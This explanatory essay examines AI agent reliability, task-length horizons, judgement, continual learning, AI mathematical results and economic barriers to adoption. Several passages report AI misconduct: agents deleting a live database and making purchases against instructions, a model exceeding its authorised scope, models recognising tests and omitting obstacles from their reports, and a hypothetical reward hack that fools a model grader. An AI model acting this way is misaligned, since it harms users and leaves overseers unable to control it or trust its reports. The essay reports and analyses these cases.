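METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can score. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks involving text from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and had 41 language models attempt examples of them. People with experience of the work gave the results over 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

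The models met that standard 60% of the time. Their success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. Under Ord's rule, by contrast, an agent that completes 60% of one-hour tasks would complete only 0.6% of ten-hour tasks.

The flat curve is encouraging because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, but they are low even for short tasks. The fitted formula gives a success rate of about 73% for a one-minute task, 62% for 100 minutes and 55% for 1,000 minutes. Taken literally, it implies that the models would succeed half the time on tasks of about 100 hours, but would not reach 80% at any realistic length. When a model fails more than a quarter of one-minute tasks, the cause is unlikely to be errors accumulating over many steps. More plausibly, the model lacked information about the job or misunderstood what the worker wanted.

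Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's estimates. But task length affects success so little in these data that doubling it is only a small improvement. They also estimate that the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If this continued, models would succeed at 88–97% of the tasks by 2030, but going from 30% failures to 1% would take 11 to 14 years. Under Ord's rule, by contrast, the failure rate would halve every four months if the horizon doubled every four months.

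The ratings have weaknesses. A worker may accept a report without noticing a mistake, and the models only had to produce text, not act in a live system where one wrong step can spoil the rest. Workers also estimated the task lengths themselves, and errors in those estimates would make length seem to matter less than it does. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Still, the flat curve and METR's steep one can both be right, because they describe different kinds of work.

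### Success on real research work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at work their own staff give them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

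Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points, whereas a constant failure rate would cut it from 46% to about 21%. The kind of task makes a bigger difference. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

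The tasks AI can handle are much shorter when it must succeed more often. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, which can be up to ten times as long as it takes a specialist. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long as Naam's, which he attributes to the messiness of real work.

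Naam concludes that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. That seems right for work that requires 80% success, but in the same OpenAI data, success on long tasks has at least doubled since March.

### Checking, repairing and trying again

An agent can often fix a mistake it notices, which the compounding calculation ignores. If the agent in the example with 100 steps at 99% each repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and the chance of finishing rises from 37% to 90%. Better checking can therefore improve reliability as much as making one-tenth as many mistakes.

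Ord points out that human success rates fall more slowly with task length than his rule predicts. About half of the people in METR's data succeeded at 1.5-hour tasks. The rule therefore predicts 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, although mixing people of different skill levels would produce the same pattern.

By 2025, METR had found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed, but they still did not do this dependably. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had runs in which it went off course and never recovered. Current models are much stronger, so the result is mainly useful as an example of how a long task can go wrong.

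Retrying also helps, as long as someone can tell a good result from a bad one. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, seven attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time, and a perfect check would find it. But if an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, seven attempts are no better than one. The high agreement between METR's repeated runs suggests that some of the failures it recorded would recur on every attempt.

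The check has to be reliable too. If only one attempt in ten is right, and the check accepts all of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, 31% of the accepted results will be wrong. A second attempt also doesn't help if an agent has already deleted the only copy of a database or sent money to the wrong person.

When an agent's work can't easily be checked automatically, a person has to check it. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and an agent gets it right 80% of the time. If checking takes half an hour and the person redoes the failures, the person spends an average of 1.3 hours per task, saving about two-thirds of the time. If checking takes three and a half hours, the average rises to 4.3 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. The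 same error rate may be unacceptable in an agent that acts without review.

The most optimistic reply is that rapid progress will soon make these calculations obsolete. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that progress on some abilities remains exponential, though models lag on tasks that are hard to check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

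Under Ord's original rule, a model's 50% horizon is 69 times as long as its 99% horizon, so closing the gap takes about six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would be able to complete 99% of the time, in 22 months, tasks that they complete half the time today. The two other curves in the table give 28 and 32 months. If the workers' ratings are a better guide to ordinary office work, the same improvement could take more than ten years. The right estimate probably depends on how much of the work a computer can check.

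### Staying within instructions

An agent can complete a task and still be unreliable, for example by using a password it was not allowed to use. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Both agents were capable enough to do the job but did not reliably stay within their limits.

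In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a Wall Street Journal report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unreliability delayed a model that was otherwise capable enough to sell. By the counterfactual test, this is mostly a technical barrier, since a version that respected its limits would have removed the reason for the delay. People still have to decide how often a model can exceed its scope and still be released, and a less cautious company might have released the same model.

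Even rare breaches add up when agents do a lot of work. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and oversteps its instructions in one action out of 10,000 does so about once every ten days, but a company with 1,000 such agents has about 100 breaches a day. Most will probably be harmless. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that agents' failures often include a few catastrophes among many minor problems. It says evaluators should also measure whether an agent can recover from a failure and whether people can keep control of it.

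It is hard to prove that breaches are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 oversteps the limits, a developer needs about 30,000 test actions with no breach, and the tests have to resemble real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model OpenAI released in November showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which makes the work harder for a person to check.

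Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but more ability at mathematics or programming would not necessarily fix that kind of failure.

A company can also limit the damage by giving an agent fewer permissions. An agent that can draft payments but not send them can't pay the wrong person. But someone then has to approve each payment, so the agent saves less work.

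### The long road to driverless cars

Driverless cars show how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable service. In 1995, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a journey of about 2,850 miles across the United States. Researchers worked the pedals throughout and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. Ten years later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA.

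Many people expected the rest to follow quickly. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened rides without a human driver to the general public in 2020, but only around Phoenix, Arizona. By early 2026, it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

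Most driving is routine, but driverless cars took a long time to develop because they must also handle an enormous variety of rare situations. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have realised that she was there. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service a year later.

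Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team, calls this slow progress a march of nines. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that his team gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there, or about one every two years. By coincidence, Ord's rule gives the same rate for AI agents if their horizons double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, each nine would take one year.

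The results are now good where Waymo operates. In 2025, its researchers published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, based on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. The company has an interest in the result, but the paper was peer-reviewed and much of the crash data is public. However, 56.7 million miles is too few to conclude much about deaths alone. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even with no deaths, a company would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better.

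Waymo's cars still request help from remote workers in unclear situations. The workers answer questions or suggest a path but do not steer. The company said in February 2026 that about 70 of them were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. This works well unless many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights, the requests piled up, and some cars blocked the road while they waited.

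### How much of the delay was regulatory

Driverless taxis were slow to arrive even in states that allowed them, so most of the delay was presumably technical rather than regulatory. Arizona welcomed testing from 2015 and imposed few restrictions. Waymo began driving there without anyone at the wheel in 2017, but took another three years to open driverless rides to the general public. Texas has also had permissive rules since 2017, but when Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, it still put an employee in the passenger seat to watch over the car.

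California regulators did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023, almost three years after the company opened its service around Phoenix. Regulation caused some of the delay, but San Francisco is also a harder place to drive, and the Cruise accident two months after the approval suggests that the regulators had some reason to be cautious. They were asking for evidence of reliability, which takes many miles of driving to collect.

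Regulation matters more once a company has that evidence. In 2025, New York State still required a person behind the wheel, however well Waymo's cars drove elsewhere. A company also has to buy cars, build depots and map each new city. These non-technical barriers now cause a larger share of the delay than they did in 2015, but they became important only after engineers had spent decades on the technical ones.

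## Judgement, learning on the job and original ideas

An agent that has all the data it needs and almost never makes errors could still be a disappointing colleague. It might pick the wrong project, forget within days what it had worked out, or never suggest anything new. Researchers therefore often treat judgement, learning on the job and originality as separate barriers that more data and fewer errors would not remove.

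### Decisions without a score

Judgement here means choosing well when no quick or agreed test shows whether the choice was right. Lawyers need it to decide whether to settle a case, and scientists to decide when to abandon a project.

The argument that judgement is hard to teach with current methods starts from the fact that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. If a company opens an office in Lisbon, it may take three years to find out whether that was wise, and nobody will ever know what would have happened otherwise. Luck also makes skill hard to detect. If a good manager's decisions turned out well 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, it would take about 200 decisions to have a good chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence.

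Experts often disagree about the score as well. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A model trained on these decisions would learn partly from noise.

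But people don't acquire judgement mainly from scores either. A young lawyer may see only a few dozen cases through to the end, and learns the rest from books and colleagues. Language models are trained on a great deal of this kind of material. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. Judgement is harder to train without a score, but a model can evidently learn some of it anyway.

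### Rubrics and model graders

Developers can also create a score. An expert writes a rubric, or marking scheme, for one task, and a second AI model uses it to grade each attempt. For a memo on settling a lawsuit, the rubric might give two points for estimating the cost of a trial and one for considering the client's reputation, and deduct five for citing a case that doesn't exist. Reinforcement learning then uses the total as the reward. Alternatively, the grader can compare two memos without a rubric and choose the better one.

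This method's weakness is that training rewards whatever the grader scores highly. A grader that gives slightly higher scores to long or confident answers will produce a model that writes long, confident answers. Suppose an attempt's score is its real quality plus the grader's error, and the two vary equally. If the developer keeps the best-scoring attempt, half of its apparent lead over the average will typically be error.

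Outright tricks are worse, and they become more likely with more training. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 happens to include an official-looking sentence saying that the memo has already passed review, and the grader gives it full marks. The trick probably won't appear in 16 attempts, but it will appear about ten times in 10,000, and each time training will make it more common.

Developers can use several graders, hide the rubric from the model, and have people inspect the highest-scoring answers. These measures work against tricks a person can spot, but help much less if people can't tell a wise decision from a persuasive account of a poor one.

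An imperfect grader can still improve a model through training if it ranks better attempts above worse ones often enough. Recognising good work is also often easier than producing it.

### Six days to answer a research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents exercise judgement in AI research. They took a central question from each of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS and not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

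The agents did essentially all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to patch only one software bug. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

Even so, the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents went wrong when those ideas failed in small, badly designed tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and tried no more, though it had 110 hours left. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap".

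The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers, which makes the study an informal test of model graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed fatal objections alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they needed to redesign the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

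Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their experiment can't show that such a reviewer exists, because both papers were poor. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, but it would be useless for training because every attempt would get the same score.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the team found much the same failures when it repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lack of money is not a good explanation for them, since both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The result is fairly strong evidence about the models of mid-2026, but newer ones may do better.

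### Why a deployed model does not learn

People usually get better at a job by doing it. This kind of lasting improvement from experience is called continual learning, and most deployed models lack it. The developer freezes the weights after training, and every user gets the same ones, however many times the model has made the same mistake.

Developers have several reasons to keep the weights fixed. One copy of a model can serve many users at once, whereas a separately trained version for each customer would need its own memory. Developers also test a model before release, and the results would be a weaker guide to its behaviour if the weights changed every night. A model that learned from its users could also leak one customer's secrets to another, or learn something harmful that a user deliberately taught it.

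The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights in a neural network contribute to many different abilities, so training a model on a company's invoices may make it worse at chemistry.

Developers mostly get around this by giving the model text to read. The context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once, and a window of a million tokens holds about 800,000 words. An employee who reads, hears and writes 40,000 words a day would fill it in 20 working days. After that, the software has to summarise or discard something. The agents in the NeurIPS experiments acknowledged their instructions about how long to explore but then did not follow them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to information lost when the software condensed the history.

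An agent can also keep notes in a file and read them before the next task. This works well for facts, such as which client wants invoices in euros, but seems to work less well for skills. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, played a complex board game and wrote down what they had learned. The models had not improved after 30 trials, by which time most people would have. The notes may have failed because a skill is hard to write down, or because the models recorded the wrong lessons, which would be another failure of judgement.

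Memory can make a large difference within a single task. It tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores with no change to the model's weights. Some of what looks like an inability to learn may therefore come from how developers store and retrieve the model's history.

### Changing the weights after release

Researchers have made some progress on updating weights safely. In 2025, a group at MIT published a method called SEAL, in which a model writes study notes on a passage and then trains on them. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But its performance on earlier material declined as the researchers added more updates.

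Later that year, researchers at Meta reduced the forgetting by using a model with many built-in memory slots and changing only the slots most relevant to each new fact. Ordinary retraining on new facts lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 89%, while the new method lowered it by 11%. Both groups used small models and mostly taught them facts, which is very different from learning to run a warehouse.

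A slower alternative is for the developer to keep post-training the same model and release a new version every few months. Chan and colleagues mention this repeated post-training as a way to avoid waiting for a new pretraining run. If the training data includes records of what worked for customers, the model can learn from thousands of workplaces at once, which no employee can do. But it learns only when the developer trains it, and one small firm's peculiar accounting system will hardly affect a model that serves everyone.

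This matters in jobs where a newcomer needs six months to become useful and what they learn in that time can't simply be written in a handbook, but not much for a task that takes an afternoon.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of what a newcomer learns is tacit knowledge. In The Gradient, Ramani and Wang quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". They also borrow the writer Dan Wang's example that someone with a well-equipped kitchen and a very detailed recipe still won't cook a great dish without some experience of cooking. They conclude that AI may have to learn by doing, but find it hard to imagine a company letting it learn that way to run a multinational firm or teach a child to swim.

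Polanyi's point was a serious obstacle for older AI systems, which followed rules programmers had written. It is less of a problem for systems that learn from examples. Few English speakers can explain why "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, yet language models learned the correct order from text. A model doesn't need an expert's explanation if it has enough examples of what the expert saw and did.

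Ramani and Wang quote the economist Friedrich Hayek on a different problem. He objected to assuming that a single mind could have all the relevant knowledge. A warehouse manager may know that one driver is usually late on Fridays and that a certain customer complains but always pays. She could easily write this down, but nobody has asked her to, and some of it will be out of date next month. Ramani and Wang say that in their own work they constantly meet questions that some expert can answer but no book or website answers well.

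Companies could try to capture both kinds of knowledge by recording people at work. A firm that recorded 1,000 employees for a year would have about two million hours of screens, calls and messages. The recordings would probably capture a lot of routine office work, because most of what employees respond to in that work is on the screen.

The recordings would be less useful when they leave out the decisive information. If a buyer rejects a supplier because the factory floor looked chaotic, the company's records may show only the rejection. Recordings also show the results of the choices experts made but not of the alternatives, so a model that imitates them will tend to repeat the experts' mistakes. Employees may be reluctant to demonstrate their most valuable skills to a system that could replace them. The kind of knowledge Hayek described also goes out of date, so one large recording project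 would not be enough. The model would need continuing access to the workplace, through its context or new training.

AI's difficulty with tacit knowledge therefore comes partly from a shortage of data and partly from fixed weights. There is little reason to think AI can't acquire this knowledge in principle, but nobody has published a large test of how much a model learns from watching people do a whole job.

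### What counts as an original idea

An original idea can be a new solution to a known problem, a problem nobody had thought to pose, or a concept that changes what people ask. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested the demanding test of whether a system could invent the game of Go, not just play it.

Some argue that original ideas are hard to get from current methods because nothing in training requires them. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have already written, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answering questions others have set. On this view, a model can become extremely good at combining known ideas without ever having a new one.

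Mathematics offers the best evidence on whether AI can find new solutions, because a proof can be both original and checkable. High scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 are weak evidence of originality, since the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. Open problems are a better test, and AI's record on them changed a lot within about a year.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list did not know about. In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five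 of its proofs were probably correct, but that experts found an error in one that OpenAI had been confident about. In May, another unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, this result has already inspired further work.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

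On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 372 groups equal about 9% of that number, although a group is not exactly the same as a solved problem and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

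Most of the results are not yet accepted mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. It also corrected 14 others, and a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

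Some of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Argentine outlet Infobae's article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that 42% of the main results had one in late November. A successful check leaves very little doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to make sure that the Lean statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the result matters.

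The first of these checks has already caused a problem. In September, the same model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI also says its model has proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematics of particle physics. The claim is weak evidence for now because OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof.

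OpenAI and Anthropic made even larger claims on 23 November, when they separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that certain easily defined formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a Czech report, says that Anthropic's proof passed three independent checking programs, but that no thorough review by human mathematicians was publicly available.

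### New solutions and new questions

If even half of these results hold up, AI can find new solutions to hard problems that people have posed. It is less clear whether the ideas are original. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The mathematician Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", while others thought it mainly showed superhuman patience in combining known ideas.

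People also do a lot of mathematics by combining known pieces, so this objection is weaker than it seems. It would be more serious if AI never produced a method useful beyond the problem at hand. Root.cz notes that several of the November results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are multidimensional arrays of numbers. If mathematicians confirm those results and start using the framework themselves, it will be hard to call the framework mere recombination.

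There is less evidence that AI can choose good questions. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, because these questions are very specialised or run against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model has some ability to find questions worth asking. To measure that ability, people would need the prompts and the thousands of failed attempts as well as the successes. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has not released the prompts. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the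 results.

Credit is even harder to assign in the laboratory sciences, where no computer can check the result. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzyme system may still be a real discovery, but the case provides little evidence of whether Claude had the idea. To find out, someone would have to establish what Claude contributed beyond the information it was given.

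### How much AI research is automatic

AI companies are now trying to measure how much of their own research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. "Leads" means that AI completes the work with only high-level human supervision.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which it acknowledges is a weakness. A model may be better at detecting confidence in a plan than quality, as in the example of the lawsuit memo, and it may score work by a similar model too highly. If the ratings are always too high by the same amount, the increase is still informative, even though the 26% is too high. If Anthropic changed the rater or the instructions during those months, that could explain part of the increase.

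Claude's share can also rise without people doing less. Suppose Anthropic's staff do 100 units of research, and Claude adds 35 units of routine experiments that nobody would have had time for. If the index counts work by volume, Claude's share is 26%, although it has not taken over any human tasks. We also can't tell much from such a count about who decides which research is worth doing.

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, but more than half of those successes needed human help. The agents therefore completed fewer than 18% of the tasks on their own. OpenAI's figures do not show whether the help was a hint about a password or the central idea, and the agents are much further from working alone if it was the central idea.

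### A lasting gap or a closing one

People who think the gap will last can point out that AI's greatest successes are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. In the NeurIPS experiments, the agents had a clear question, money to spare and accurate criticism, and still didn't change their approach. Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software that guided the agents. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same error of judgement it was supposed to correct.

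People who think the gap is closing can point to the speed of change. In 13 months, AI went from finding old papers about Erdős problems to publishing computer-checked proofs of major conjectures. OpenAI's agents also complete long research tasks far more often than they did in March. The NeurIPS experiments showed small signs of progress too. Pilot runs without extended reasoning had produced much worse papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a realistic dataset, whereas the earlier agents had relied mostly on artificial ones.

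The disagreement is largely about whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to work that nobody can check quickly. Deciding which approach to a proof to pursue also takes judgement, which is some reason to expect that they do. But a mathematical agent gets a clear signal when an approach fails, whereas the NeurIPS agents had to decide whether an idea was wrong or they had tested it badly.

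Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, which would be a good test of whether judgement carries over. If it does, the original authors should soon start to accept some of the agents' papers. If not, the papers will continue to score 1 or 2 out of 6 even as agents get better at proofs and engineering.

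## The case that the hardest obstacles are legal, institutional and economic

Even if an agent's papers started to pass review, laboratories would still have to pay for the agent, trust it and rearrange their work around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that steps like these will set the pace for AI as a whole. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

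### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an idea to its economic effects into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, applies this to law: a new model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

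Narayanan's World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its title with the essay, gives each stage its own measure and speed limits.

| Stage | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Product development | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability and the final work of fitting a model to a job |
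| Adoption | Surveys of use | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Diffusion | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Suppose a method takes one year to invent, two to turn into a product, five for most firms to adopt and twelve for them to reorganise around. Its full effect arrives after 20 years, and inventing it instantly would save only one year. The stages overlap in practice, but the later ones would still take most of the time.

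The model for this argument is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This change gained them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could lay out the factory in the order of the work. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

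Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that people often mistake deployment for diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of users access to a new ability overnight, but that doesn't show that they use it. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan's talk cites an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate today's AI agents.

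The theory doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a system that improved its own design would not remove them. Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If he is right, a hospital that keeps AI away from its patients also prevents it from getting the experience that would improve it.

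### Laws, payments and customers

Some laws reserve a task for a licensed person. The licence mostly determines who has to sign the work and answer for it. Doctors and lawyers use AI every day, so the investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Ramani and Wang in The Gradient, exaggerates when he says that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy". But even if AI can draft a prescription in a second, a doctor may have to read the patient's notes before signing, and the time this takes limits how many patients a clinic can treat. A better model won't raise that limit as long as the law or the doctor requires the reading.

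Liability is different because its cost depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a missed tumour costs a hospital $1 million in damages. If a system misses a tumour in one of every 10,000 scans, liability adds $100 to the cost of each scan, and at one in a million it adds $1. More reliable technology therefore lowers this barrier, although courts still have to decide whether the hospital or the software company pays.

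Organisations also have to change how they work when they adopt an AI tool. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, says that hospitals need a definition of an AI-related safety event, a way for staff to report one, checks of the tool's performance against the vendor's claims, and training for clinicians. Much of this costs about the same however often the hospital uses the tool. If these fixed costs come to $100,000 a year, a hospital that uses the tool on 10,000 scans a year pays $10 a scan, and one that uses it on 500,000 pays 20 cents.

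The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge reports that larger firms adopt AI faster, and fixed costs may help explain why. Its analysis of a British management survey finds that firms cannot simply use AI off the shelf. Li, Zhu and Hua (2025), in *Overcoming the Organizational Barriers to AI Adoption*, blame rigid workflows, entrenched power and employees' fear of replacement more than the technology.

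A hospital can lose money by using an AI tool that works well. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu point out that where insurers pay hospitals for each procedure, AI that makes procedures unnecessary reduces hospital income. If a model prevents 100 admissions a year that would each have brought in $5,000 more than they cost, the hospital loses $500,000 a year and also pays for the model. A more accurate model that prevented more admissions would increase the loss, so this barrier is economic rather than technical.

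In law, the gains from AI can cancel out. Ramani and Wang quote a lawyer who expects AI to put the 1,000 most likely edge cases into the first draft of a contract, and the parties to then argue over them for weeks. Each side does more work because the other does, and their clients end up with much the same deal.

Customers may also prefer to deal with a person. Ramani and Wang argue that education is largely about motivating students, and that healthcare includes emotional support as well as diagnosis. People still watch human chess players, decades after computers overtook them. But a parent who would choose a human tutor at equal fees may choose differently when the human costs $60 an hour and the AI costs $20 a month. Some customers who prefer a person also just want good service, and would accept it from a machine.

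### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that he has since withdrawn the forecast, and that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

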